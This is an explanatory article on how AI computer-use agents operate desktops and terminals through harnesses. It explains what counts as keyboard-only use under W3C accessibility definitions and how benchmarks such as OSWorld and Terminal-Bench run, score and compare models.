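# Keyboard-operating AI agents and what computer-use tests measure

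## How a model operates a computer

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out tasks on a computer by reading the screen and sending keyboard and mouse input. A user writes an instruction in ordinary language, such as to rename some files or fix a document's margins, and the model works through menus, dialogs and folders until it finishes the task or ends the attempt. The models are large language models, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, in versions that accept images as well as text. Researchers compare them on fixed sets of tasks called benchmarks, some of which restrict the model to the keyboard. A score depends on both the model and the software that connects it to the machine, so knowing how that connection works helps in interpreting the score.

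### The loop

A language model takes in text and images and outputs text. To let it operate a computer, developers wrap it in a program called a harness. The harness captures the screen, sends the image to the model along with the instruction, reads the reply, and performs the click or keystroke that the reply specifies. This cycle repeats until the model's reply marks the task as finished or impossible, or until the harness reaches a preset step limit. A model running in such a loop is called an agent.

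The model's observation is what it receives before each action, usually a screenshot. Some harnesses instead send an accessibility tree, the list of buttons, text fields and their positions that operating systems maintain for screen-reading software, and some send both. The action space is the set of actions the harness will carry out, which the model learns from a written description. In the description in *T2T Technical Report* (2026), the model has a mouse and a keyboard but no terminal or applications menu, and must start programs by clicking desktop icons. According to the same description, the harness presses the keys in a combination in the order named and releases them in reverse, so that Ctrl+C arrives as one chord rather than two separate keystrokes.

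*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the standard test for these agents, describes the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. The computer has a state *s*, which covers everything in memory and on disk. The model receives only an observation *o* of that state and picks an action *a* from the action space *A*. A transition function *T*: *S* × *A* → *S* gives the next state, and a reward function *R*: *S* × *A* → [0, 1] gives the score at the end. Partial observability causes trouble in practice because a screenshot doesn't show what is on the clipboard or whether the file on disk matches the one in the window. The model has to infer these from its earlier actions.

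The action space can vary even within one benchmark. Xie and colleagues let the model write short Python scripts of mouse and keyboard commands, which can include loops. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes the original OSWorld setup as 11 basic operations, including key, type, click, drag, scroll, wait and terminate. A model that can put fifty keystrokes into one loop gets more done per step than one that has to send them one at a time.

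Harnesses also differ in how many models they use. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed one called Agent S2, in which a large model plans each step in words and a smaller vision model turns the plan into screen coordinates. The harness then performs the action, and the large model checks the new screenshot to judge whether it worked. Planning and judging took about 87% of the running time, while taking screenshots and performing actions took about 3%. Later steps ran slower than early ones because each request to the model included the history of all earlier steps. One agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which Abhyankar and colleagues would expect a beginner to do in under 30 seconds.

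Those 2025 timings are out of date. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) found in *cua-speedrun* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on its low reasoning setting, took about 90 seconds per task on 50 selected OSWorld tasks.

### Duplicating two slides

Suppose a twelve-slide presentation is open in LibreOffice Impress, a free counterpart of PowerPoint, and the instruction is to duplicate the last two slides. The table is a handwritten example of the steps, not a log of a real run. OSWorld accepts these commands, which come from pyautogui, a Python library that generates mouse and keyboard input. The numbers in brackets are made-up pixel positions.

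| Step | What the screenshot shows | Action the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slide 1 in the main window, small pictures of slides 1 to 5 down the left side | `moveTo(120, 500); scroll(-200)` |
| 2 | The left side now shows slides 8 to 12 | `click(120, 700)` |
| 3 | Slide 11 has a highlight around it | `keyDown('shift'); click(120, 860); keyUp('shift')` |
| 4 | Slides 11 and 12 both have highlights | `hotkey('ctrl', 'c')` |
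| 5 | No visible change | `hotkey('ctrl', 'v')` |
| 6 | The left side shows fourteen slides | `hotkey('ctrl', 's')` |
| 7 | A dialog offers a choice of file format | `press('enter')` |
| 8 | The dialog has gone | `DONE` |

Step 5 is an example of the partial observability described above. Copying doesn't change the screen, and a model that took this as a sign of failure might copy again or start over. A plan made at step 1 would probably not anticipate an interruption like step 7. Of the seven steps before the model stops, the last four use only the keyboard. In this version, the model needs a pointer only to find and select the slides.

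An agent could also use the *Duplicate Slide* menu command, which inserts a copy directly after the current slide, according to LibreOffice's help page. Running it on slide 11 and then on the original slide 12 would produce the order 11, 11, 12, 12, while copying and pasting the pair gives 11, 12, 11, 12. The instruction is ambiguous about which order the user wants, and a scoring program that accepts only one would fail an agent that produced the other.

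Published logs of real runs look much the same, apart from notation. In one from *ComputerSD* (2026), the task is to switch on auto-save in Impress. The agent opens the Tools menu with `{"action": "left_click", "coordinate": [251, 68]}`, then clicks Options at `[268, 467]`. In *ScreenAgent* (2024), an agent asked to delete the second slide of a presentation right-clicked the slide's thumbnail, at 100 pixels across and 282 down, to open a menu. Models usually write a sentence or two of reasoning before each call. To align one of three text boxes, the agent in a run from *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) notes that slide 3 is now displayed, decides to click the text to select it, and then looks for the alignment command under Format.

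A model can fail a task by choosing the wrong type of action. When Aggarwal and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview at its low reasoning setting, it repeatedly tried to enter spreadsheet text with the action for key combinations instead of the one for typing. It averaged 56 steps per task and scored 33.6%. At the medium setting, it averaged 32.5 steps and scored 57.6%.

The timing of a screenshot also affects what the model sees. A typical harness takes two or three seconds to return a new screenshot after an action, which happens to give the application time to respond. When Aggarwal and colleagues cut the delay to between 2 and 28 milliseconds, the screenshot could arrive before the application had reacted. In one case, a model opened the Save As dialog, but the screenshot it received didn't show the dialog. The dialog appeared in the next screenshot, 5.8 seconds later, with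 no action in between.

### How OSWorld runs and scores a task

OSWorld has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. They involve the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird email program, the VLC media player, the GIMP image editor, the code editor VS Code, LibreOffice and basic system tools. Xie and colleagues drew most of the tasks from forums, tutorials and how-to sites. In total, 268 tasks use one application and 101 use several. Eight depend on Google Drive and often break when network conditions change. XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, says on its home page, *OSWorld*, that it accepts results on the other 361 as equally valid.

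Every attempt happens inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. This contains any damage. It also makes the test repeatable, because the harness can save a snapshot of the whole machine and restore it before each attempt. The harness then follows a configuration file to download the documents for the task, open the right program and arrange the windows. Many tasks begin partway through somebody's work, with files already open, and the full set of tasks has 302 different starting states.

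Once the agent stops, a script inspects the machine. It might compare the saved presentation with a reference copy, or read the browser's cookies to see whether the agent deleted the right ones. This final-state check scores only the result, so an agent can pass some OSWorld tasks with a typed command and hardly touch the graphical interface. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 such checking functions. A run earns 1 for success, a fraction for partial success on some tasks, and 0 otherwise. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, usually because the instruction concerns a feature that the software doesn't have, and the agent earns the point on those by answering `FAIL`. The success rate is the average score over all tasks.

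The step limit has a large effect on that average, so success rates are hard to compare unless their step limits are given. Xie and colleagues stopped their agents after 15 steps, while many recent results come from runs of up to 100. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the maintainers' own results workbook, lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100 on the same tasks. A higher limit doesn't always help. The older Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 31.2% with 15 steps to 43.9% with 50, then fell to 41.4% with 100.

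The human baseline is 72.36%, set by computer science students who had basic software skills but had not seen the tasks or the programs before. Their median time per task was about 112 seconds. They succeeded 84.91% of the time on tasks that took people under a minute, and 49.57% of the time on those that took over three minutes. Somebody who uses GIMP or LibreOffice every day would presumably do better than these students. A model that scores above 72.36% has beaten first-time users of the software, which is a real achievement but a more modest one than "better than humans" suggests.

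### From 12% to 86%

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, by Sager, Meyer and colleagues, traces early computer-use agents to reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, with examples going back to 2009. Test environments of that period, such as MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks, allowed clicking and typing, but Xie and colleagues note that they often left out ordinary actions like right-clicking or holding Ctrl while selecting items. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers turned to large language models, which already have general knowledge of software. The OSWorld benchmark followed in April 2024. Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a desktop in October of that year, and in January 2025 OpenAI introduced the model behind Operator, an agent product for the web. The model works from raw screenshots with a virtual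 mouse and keyboard, and pauses for the user's confirmation before sensitive steps such as entering login details. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reports a score of 38.1% on OSWorld, against 22.0% for the best earlier system.

The best model score in the 2024 paper by Xie and colleagues was 12.24%, achieved by GPT-4 reading accessibility trees as text, without screenshots. The best score from screenshots alone was 5.80%, which is a fairer baseline for measuring progress because today's leading models work from screenshots. Xie and colleagues also examined 550 failed runs and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than three quarters of them, often when the plan itself was sound.

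By July 2025 the top score was 60.76%, set by CoACT-1, a harness that combines several models. That month the maintainers released OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the benchmark, after working through some 300 reports of faulty tasks and scoring scripts. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) still compares models with the original study's human estimate of about 72%, which comes from students who took the unrepaired test. If the faults lowered the students' scores, the true human score on the current tasks is somewhat higher.

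Models have passed the 72.36% line by enough that this may not matter much. In the category for single models that use neither accessibility trees nor code, the first verified results above that line date from April 20, 2026, when H Company's Holo3 scored 80.4% and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 73.1%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 leads the category with 86.0%, from a run dated August 1, 2026, with a limit of 100 steps. Anthropic's system card reports 85.0% for Fable 5, according to R&D World (2026), and the best laboratory-reported result that Aggarwal and colleagues list is 86.1%. These three scores are effectively the same, because one percentage point on 361 tasks is fewer than four tasks. The highest verified score of any kind is 90.2%, from Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a harness that can also execute code.

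Aggarwal and colleagues got higher scores in their own runs, with 91.6% for both GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Those runs cover 50 tasks and count partial credit, so they aren't comparable with the verified list, but they suggest that the original task set leaves little room for higher scores. Laboratories have started to switch to newer tests. The benchmark table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement omits OSWorld-Verified and includes OSWorld 2.0, the successor that XLANG Lab released in June 2026.

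## What counts as a keyboard interface

The agents behind the OSWorld scores above could use a mouse as well as a keyboard. Some tests allow only the keyboard, but the harness supplies the keystrokes and nobody presses a physical key, so "keyboard interface" needs a definition. The most careful one comes from web accessibility, where people had to decide what "works without a mouse" means long before today's computer-use agents existed.

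### The W3C definition

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). Success criterion 2.1.1 requires that users be able to operate all of a page's functions "through a keyboard interface without requiring specific timings for individual keystrokes". The only exception is for functions that depend on the path of a user's movement and not just its endpoints. W3C's official commentary, *Understanding SC 2.1.1 Keyboard (Level A)*, defines a keyboard interface as the "interface used by software to obtain keystroke input".

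This definition doesn't mention hardware. In a 2001 mailing-list exchange preserved in a message from McCathieNevile, one participant noted that people who use Morse code or a single switch also reach the browser through the keyboard interface, because their equipment generates characters. W3C's *Keyboard*, an older version of the commentary, describes a touchscreen handheld whose programs can receive keystrokes from handwriting recognition. For software outside the browser, W3C's *Guidance on Applying WCAG 2 to Non-Web Information and Communications Technologies (WCAG2ICT)* describes the keyboard interface as a service of the operating system or other platform that passes keystrokes to programs. A program that accepts keyboard input only from its own on-screen keyboard doesn't meet the requirement, because users can't substitute a different input device.

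In February, W3C (2026) published a draft of WCAG 3 that lists possible sources of keystrokes, including speech recognition, software that reads Morse code from a user's breaths, and "AI of all sorts". A model whose harness injects keystrokes therefore uses a keyboard interface in W3C's sense, even on a machine with no keyboard attached. The draft could change, but the existing definition leads to the same conclusion.

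The criterion is a standard that plenty of software doesn't meet. A program may accept Ctrl+S and still have a color picker that responds only to clicks, so an agent can fail a keyboard-only task that nobody could have done with keys. W3C's examples help judge which tasks are fair. Freehand drawing and watercolor painting fall under the exception. Drawing straight lines, resizing windows and dragging an object to a destination don't, because only the endpoints matter. A keyboard-only test can therefore reasonably include moving a file into a folder, but a freehand sketch would mostly measure the limits of the keyboard.

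Software can also meet the criterion in ways that are hard to discover. W3C would pass a search form whose Submit button works only with a pointer, because pressing Enter in the text field also submits the search. An agent that keeps pressing Tab to find the button will never reach it, although submitting the search takes one keystroke.

### Focus, keys and strings

A click specifies a pair of screen coordinates, but a keystroke goes to whatever has keyboard focus. W3C's WCAG 3 draft defines this focus as the "point in the content where any keyboard actions would take effect". In most programs, Tab moves the focus to the next button or field and Shift+Tab moves it back. If an agent types a file name while the focus is still in the document, the name ends up in the document. Some software, including many games, has no focus and ties each key directly to a function.

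Sighted users find the keyboard focus by looking for a highlight, often a thin outline around a button. Under the WCAG 3 draft, a custom highlight would need to cover at least the area of a two-pixel border, with a contrast ratio of 3:1 between the focused and unfocused states. A highlight that small is hard to find in a screenshot, especially if the harness has shrunk the image to fit the model's limits. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for Claude's desktop-control tool, describes a zoom action for text that is illegible in a reduced screenshot, and focus outlines are probably hard to make out for the same reason.

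The tool has 17 actions, three of which send keystrokes:

- `key` presses one key or a combination such as Ctrl+S, and can repeat it up to 100 times.
- `hold_key` keeps a key or combination down for up to 300 seconds.
- `type` enters a string of text wherever the focus is.

Ten of the others move, click, drag or scroll with the pointer, and one reports where the pointer is. Of the last three, one takes a screenshot, one zooms in and one waits. Developers can switch off any action in the tool's settings, so disabling the eleven pointer actions creates a keyboard-only condition. Holding a key is mainly useful in games. Accessible software shouldn't need it, because W3C gives a long key press as an example of the timing requirements that criterion 2.1.1 rules out.

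A strict keyboard-only condition excludes Anthropic's scroll action, which turns a mouse wheel and can take coordinates. The agent can still use Page Down, which Anthropic suggests anyway for applications where the scroll action has no effect. Scrolling is easy to misclassify as keyboard input because it doesn't need a target point. *AutoGUIWorld* (Hunyuan AI Data Team, 2026), a project that generates training data for agents, groups it with typing and key combinations for that reason.

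The `type` action makes it hard to compare runs by counting actions. A letter of 3,000 characters takes at least 3,000 keystrokes, but an agent can enter it with one action. Claude can also return several actions in one response, which Anthropic calls a batch, and the harness carries them out in order. A run's length can therefore be measured in responses, actions or keystrokes, and a step limit means little unless the researchers say which of these it counts.

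### Four kinds of keyboard use

Researchers and developers use "keyboard" for at least four arrangements. Two of them involve a shell, a program that runs text commands. Users normally reach a shell through a terminal, a window that displays text and passes keystrokes to the program running inside it.

| Arrangement | Action space | Usual observation | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes into a terminal | Strings, single keys and combinations, all sent to one terminal | The terminal's text | Direct use of the pointer and of graphical windows |
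| Keystrokes into a graphical interface | The same keys, sent to whatever has focus | A screenshot, an accessibility tree or both | Clicks, drags and the scroll wheel, and also the shell if the test's designers block it |
| Keyboard plus mouse | Keys, plus pointer actions with coordinates | Usually a screenshot | Commands and file edits outside the interface |
| A tool that runs commands directly | Commands or code, which the harness executes | Printed output and error messages, sometimes images | Nothing that the machine's permissions allow |

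The first and last rows are easy to confuse because the agent may write the same command in both. With keystrokes, the agent has to press Enter, wait for the output and respond to whatever the running program does. If a command opens a text editor, the next keystrokes go into the editor. If a command hangs, the agent has to notice and press Ctrl+C. A direct tool takes the whole command and returns the output, and the harness handles much of the rest. Terminus, which the next section covers, is a keystroke harness.

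According to W3C, text programs have historically taken input only through a keyboard interface. A keyboard-only rule therefore hardly restricts an agent in a terminal, but it removes the main way of using a graphical program designed for a pointer.

Real products often combine rows of the table. Anthropic's bash tool, which runs shell commands, is separate from its computer tool, but the first example in the documentation switches on both, along with a text editor. A developer who copies that example gets the last two rows together. OpenAI's `exec_py` function lets the model send Python code to a program that can operate the desktop. Code that only presses keys counts as keyboard use, but the function could also run code that opens a file and changes it, so it belongs in the last row unless the developer blocks everything except input commands. OpenAI's separate browser tools, which read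 a page's text and use its controls, needn't involve keystrokes either.

The observation can vary independently of the action space, but tests often change both at once. In *SCUBA*, Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) ran two types of agent on 300 tasks in Salesforce, a system companies use to manage customer records. The browser agents had 19 actions and received the page's text along with screenshots in which numbered boxes marked the controls. The desktop agents had 15 actions and plain screenshots. If one type scores higher, the cause could be what it sees, what it can do or the model behind it. A fair test of the keyboard restriction would change only the available actions and keep the model and observation the same.

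### Hard cases

MouseKeys is an accessibility setting that lets people move the pointer with the number keys. An agent that switched it on could click anywhere on the screen while sending only keystrokes. W3C excludes this from its definition of a keyboard interface because the application receives pointer input, and "it looks like a mouse to the application". The definition depends on how the application gets its input, not on which device the user touches. A harness that only checks whether every action is a keystroke would miss MouseKeys, so the designers of a keyboard-only test also need to disable the setting.

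A keyboard-only agent that receives screenshots is more like a person who sees the screen but can't control a mouse because of a hand tremor than like a blind person. W3C lists both groups among those who depend on keyboard access, but its definition covers only input. Screenshots show the agent the whole window at once, including buttons far from the focus, whereas a blind user has to explore the screen through speech or braille. To approximate a blind user's situation, researchers would have to replace the screenshots with the kind of information a screen reader gives.

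Pasted text counts as keyboard use when the agent copied the text itself and pressed Ctrl+V. Sometimes the harness receives a `type` action, puts the string on the clipboard and pastes it, perhaps because that is faster or handles accented letters better. W3C's *Understanding Guideline 2.1* refers to software that generates "keyboard or text input", which seems broad enough to include this. Still, a program may respond differently to a paste than to typing. A search box that offers suggestions after each letter may skip the intermediate ones, and some password fields refuse pasted text.

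A launcher is a small box that opens with a shortcut, such as Alt+F2 on many Linux desktops, and runs whatever command the user types. Using it counts as keyboard use under W3C's definition because the keystrokes go into a focused text field. But the launcher can also open a terminal, which moves the agent from the second row of the table to the first. Code editors such as VS Code, one of OSWorld's applications, have a built-in terminal. W3C's definition doesn't distinguish these cases because it covers only how input reaches a program, not what the program does with it.

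### What a shell adds

On a machine with a shell, an agent that can only type can do almost anything its user account permits. A program is a piece of text, so the agent can type one into a file and run it. It can even get the mouse back. If the machine has pyautogui, the Python library from the slide example, and allows it to control the display, the agent can type this line into a terminal:

`python3 -c "import pyautogui; pyautogui.click(120, 700)"`

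The pointer then clicks at that position, although the harness has carried out only keystrokes. The remaining limits are the account's permissions, the available software and network access, the time or step limit, and the model's knowledge of what to type.

In the notation from the first section, let *K* be the set of keystroke actions, *P* the set of pointer actions, and *R*(*A*) the set of states that an agent can reach from the starting state with actions from *A*. An agent that loses the mouse can no longer reach the states that are in *R*(*K* ∪ *P*) but not in *R*(*K*). If it has a shell and a tool like pyautogui, there are almost none of these states. Without a shell, they include every result for which the open applications provide no keys, so their number depends on the applications' designers.

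A shell is powerful because it treats different lines as different programs, not because it accepts so many possible inputs. A standard US keyboard has 95 printable characters, counting the space, so there are 95<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>198</sup>, different lines of 100 characters. A single click on a screen of 1280 by 720 pixels has only 921,600 possible positions. But an agent can type the same lines into a comment box, where each one just becomes a comment.

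Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, make a related argument from cybernetics, the mid-20th-century study of control systems. They start from Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which a controller needs at least as much variety as the system it controls. Variety is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states. For an agent, their condition is

min(*V*(*O*), *V*(*I*)) ≥ *V*(*W*)

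where *V*(*O*) is the variety of the agent's possible outputs, *V*(*I*) that of its internal representations and *V*(*W*) that of the environment. They add that a small set of tools can give an agent more effective variety than a large one if the agent can combine the small set freely. A keyboard with a shell fits that description well.

Taken literally, the condition is too strong for a real computer, because the disk alone has far more possible states than a model can represent. An agent can rename a file without tracking every bit on the disk. But Wang and colleagues are right to include the *V*(*I*) term, because it separates what an interface permits from what a model can do with it. When an agent with a shell fails, the reason is rarely the keyboard and more likely that the model didn't know the right command or misread the output.

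Without a shell, an agent can fail a whole task because of one missing shortcut. In the slide example, a keyboard-only agent that can't move the focus to the slide panel never reaches the copying and pasting, even though those steps are easy with keys. The A11y-CUA experiment, described in the section on graphical software, shows how much agents' performance drops under this restriction. Benchmarks differ in whether and how they ban shells, so readers can't tell from the label "keyboard-only" whether an agent could use one.

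### Filling blank cells three ways

Suppose a spreadsheet has the region names North in A2, South in A6, East in A10, West in A14 and Centre in A18. The three cells below each name are blank, giving 15 blanks in 20 rows, and the instruction is to fill every blank with the value above it. The spreadsheet is open with A2 selected. The counts below leave out screenshots and saving.

Using the mouse, the agent drags the small square at the corner of cell A2 down over the three blank cells, which copies the name into them. It then clicks each of the other four names and does the same. The five drags and four clicks make 9 actions.

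With the keyboard, the most obvious method takes 39 actions: copy a name, press Down and then paste, repeat those two steps twice more, and press Down again to reach the next name. An agent that knows the Fill Down shortcut, Ctrl+D in LibreOffice, needs only 14. For each name it extends the selection downward, fills it and moves on, using the repeat option for the arrow keys. An agent could also read the five names from the screenshot and type the whole column as one string, with Enter after each cell. That is a single action of 116 characters, counting each Enter.

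**By script.** With a terminal open and the Python library openpyxl installed, the agent can type about 240 characters:

```
python3 - <<'EOF'
from openpyxl import load_workbook
wb = load_workbook("sales.xlsx")
ws = wb.active
for r in range(3, 22):
    if ws.cell(r, 1).value is None:
        ws.cell(r, 1).value = ws.cell(r - 1, 1).value
wb.save("sales.xlsx")
EOF
```

This is also one action, whether the agent types it into the terminal or sends it to a tool that runs commands directly. The methods differ much more on a longer sheet, so the right-hand column below assumes 500 names with the same spacing.

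| Method | Actions for 20 rows | Actions for 2,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse, dragging from each name | 9 | 999, plus scrolling |
| Keys, copying and pasting | 39 | 3,999 |
| Keys, with Fill Down | 14 | 1,499 |
| Keys, typing the column as one string | 1 | 1, plus paging down to read the names |
| Script | 1 | 1 |

On the longer sheet, the single string would contain around 11,600 characters if the names were of similar length. The model would have to read 500 names from a series of screenshots and repeat each one four times without error. The script needs only a new end row. However, it changes the file on disk while the open window still holds the old version, so the agent may overwrite the corrected file if it later saves from that window.

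W3C's WCAG 3 draft proposes that organizations review their software to keep the number of input commands for keyboard users close to the number for everyone else. Here, the keyboard user needs 14 commands with Fill Down and 39 without it, while a mouse user needs 9. For comparison, *ANCHOR* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,777 successful desktop runs as training data, which averaged 17.24 steps.

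If each action counts as a step, the mouse method fits easily within OSWorld's original 15-step limit, and Fill Down fits with one step left for saving. Copying and pasting runs out of steps less than halfway through, even without mistakes. If the harness instead counts responses and accepts several actions in each, all 39 actions could fit into one step. A keyboard-only agent could therefore pass or fail this task with the same keystrokes, depending on how the harness counts them.

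## Terminals and games: environments built for keystrokes

Restricting an agent to the keyboard barely limits it in a terminal or in the many older games designed for keys alone. The lack of a mouse therefore can't explain an agent's failures in these environments.

### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench is the standard test for agents working in a terminal. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task consists of a written instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution. A container is a sealed-off Linux system, similar in purpose to OSWorld's virtual machines but lighter. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* gives the example of a task in which the agent must train a text classifier on Yelp reviews. The finished file must be under 150 MB and correctly classify at least 62% of a hidden set of reviews. As in OSWorld, the tests inspect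 only the result, and an agent must pass all of them to get credit.

Terminal-Bench's developers released its first 80 tasks in 2025. They chose the terminal partly because, according to the launch announcement, language models handle text best, and partly because containers make terminal environments easy to isolate. They also wrote their own agent, Terminus, to test every model in the same harness.

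### How Terminus types

In Terminal-Bench's *Terminus* (2025), the model's only tool for working in the container is a tmux session. Tmux keeps a terminal open in the background so that other software can type into it and read the text on its screen.

In the current version, Terminus 2, the model replies with a list of commands. Each has a string of keystrokes and a duration, the number of seconds to wait before the next command. The prompt in *Terminal-World* (2026) gives the example `ls -la\n`, which lists the files in a folder, with a duration of 0.1. The `\n` stands for Enter, and without it the command would be typed but not run. The table below is a handwritten example in the same notation, where `C-` means the Ctrl key.

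| What the agent wants to do | Keystrokes | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Write a one-line settings file | `echo "port = 8080" > app.conf\n` | 0.1 s |
| Open the file in nano, a text editor | `nano app.conf\n` | 1 s |
| Add a line at the top | `host = local\n` | 0.1 s |
| Save, confirm the file name and leave | `C-o`, then `\n`, then `C-x` | 0.1 s each |
| Start an installer that shows a menu | `./install.sh\n` | 1 s |
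| Choose the third option | `Down`, `Down`, then `\n` | 0.1 s each |
| Wait for the installation | None | 10 s, repeated |
| Stop it if it hangs | `C-c` | 1 s |
| Read a long log | `less install.log\n`, then a space for each page | 0.1 s each |

Enter runs a command at a shell prompt, starts a new line in nano and confirms a choice in a menu, so the agent needs to keep track of which program is receiving its keystrokes.

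A model also has to judge how long to wait. If it waits too briefly, it sees only part of the output and may mistake it for the whole. The prompt in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) recommends short waits, repeated if necessary, and sets a maximum of 60 seconds for each.

Terminus 2 also gives the model less information about errors than a direct command tool can. A Linux program ends with an exit status, a number that is 0 if the program succeeded. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) explains that Terminus 2 sends keystrokes without checking that earlier commands have finished, reads the new text on the screen once, and gets no exit status. The model can type `echo $?` to print the status, or judge from the output whether the command succeeded.

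A tool that only passes text back and forth has the opposite weakness. In a terminal, Ctrl+C interrupts the program in front and leaves the shell running. A pipe, which is a plain text channel, has no such mechanism. *Nexus* (2026), which presents a system for running agents on remote machines, includes a small test of this. The original shell session survived in both trials with a real terminal and in neither trial with a pipe. Two trials of each are very few, but the result matches how terminals are supposed to work.

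A model can have the right keys and still fail to use them. Terminal-Bench's developers describe an early run in which Terminus with GPT-4.1 had to build a Linux kernel. The model installed nano to write a file, got stuck in the editor, and gave up. It could have written the file with a single `echo` command.

### Why there is only one tool

Products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have separate tools for editing files and running commands. Terminal-Bench's developers considered these products poorly suited to comparing models. Some stop to ask the user for approval, and some work with only one company's models. A laboratory may also have designed its tools around the strengths of its own model, which would give that model an advantage over others in the same harness. When a harness provides only a single tmux session, the model has to decide for itself whether to write to a file with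 `echo` or an editor.

The second design choice was to run Terminus outside the container. An agent installed inside depends on the system it is supposed to repair, so if the task is to fix a broken network connection, the agent may be unable to reach its own model. Terminus runs as a separate Python program and connects to the container through tmux, so it can work on machines where other agents wouldn't install.

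Terminus 2 does more than relay keystrokes, however. According to Harbor's *Terminus-2*, the documentation for the current version, the harness summarizes the conversation when the model has room for fewer than 8,000 more tokens, the units of text that models process. It uses one request to write a summary, a second to generate questions about what the summary is missing, and a third to answer those questions from the full history. This gives some help to a model with a poor memory for long sessions.

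The harness is also becoming less neutral as it becomes more popular. Harbor designed Terminus 2 to collect data for reinforcement learning, and *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* is about gathering training examples from runs with the same kind of prompt. A model trained in Terminus has an advantage when tested there over one that wasn't.

### The same models with more tools

The official Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard has six models that the developers ran both in Terminus 2 and in each model maker's own product. All the runs date from May and June 2026.

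| Model | Maker's harness | Score there | Score in Terminus 2 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | 83.4% | 78.2% | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 83.1% | 80.4% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 78.9% | 74.6% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 69.7% | 66.1% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 70.7% | 70.3% | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini CLI | 66.3% | 74.4% | −8.1 |

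Five of the six models did better with their makers' tools, but by no more than about five points. Each score has a margin of error of two to three points, so the smaller differences could be chance. The sixth model, Gemini 3 Pro, did clearly better with keystrokes alone. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the editing tools, because the products also differ in their prompts and in how they manage the model's memory. Still, if dedicated tools were essential for terminal work, the Terminus scores would be much lower.

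Vals AI's results make the advantage of the makers' products look even less certain. GPT-5.5 scored 76.4% in Terminus 2 but only 57.3% in both Codex and a third harness, Factory. Its Codex score was 26 points below the official one. For the five models above that Vals AI also ran in Terminus 2, its scores are within three points of the official ones, so the problem probably lies in how it ran the other harnesses. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that some of these products set or adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways that testers can't correct. A low setting might explain why GPT-5.5 took about three and a half minutes per task in Codex and seven in Terminus 2, but it used nearly three times as many tokens in Codex, which doesn't fit that explanation well.

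Since then, models have improved until little room is left for higher scores on version 2.1. In Vals AI's last results, from October 1, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 87.6% and GPT-6 Astra scored 87.3%, both in Terminus 2. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra at 87.4% in Codex, so the gap between the two harnesses seems to have closed for that model, although the numbers come from separate testers.

Terminal-Bench 3.0 has harder tasks, and the best models at its launch, all run in their makers' own harnesses, solved about 34% of them. Version 4.0 followed with 66 tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* now ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first at 67.2%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%. Each task is worth about 1.5 percentage points, so the gap between first and third is about two tasks.

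Some failures on older versions of Terminal-Bench had little to do with the models. Version 2.1 fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, according to Snorkel AI. In some, the instructions didn't match the tests, and in others even a correct solution couldn't finish within the allotted time or memory. After the repairs, each task had been solved by at least one agent. For version 4.0, the developers gave every task the same eight-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach.

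### Terminal programs that nobody has written about

Most Terminal-Bench tasks rely on software that manuals and forum posts have covered for years. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on terminal programs too new to have such coverage. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for programs from 2026 that draw menus and panels inside a terminal, and chose 15 whose essential functions a user can discover without outside instructions. They wrote 84 tasks and gave them to six people and to agents that could send only keystrokes.

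To measure effort, they started from the keystroke-level model, a formula from the study of human-computer interaction that predicts how long a skilled user needs for a task:

*T* = *n*<sub>M</sub>*t*<sub>M</sub> + *n*<sub>K</sub>*t*<sub>K</sub> + *n*<sub>P</sub>*t*<sub>P</sub> + *n*<sub>H</sub>*t*<sub>H</sub> + *T*<sub>D</sub> + *T*<sub>R</sub>

Each *n* is a count, and each *t* is the time one operation takes. M is mental preparation, K is a key press, P is pointing at a target, and H is moving a hand between keyboard and mouse. *T*<sub>D</sub> is the time spent drawing with the pointer, and *T*<sub>R</sub> is the time spent waiting for the computer. In a program built for keys, the terms for pointing, hand movement and drawing are zero, leaving only mental preparation, key presses and waiting.

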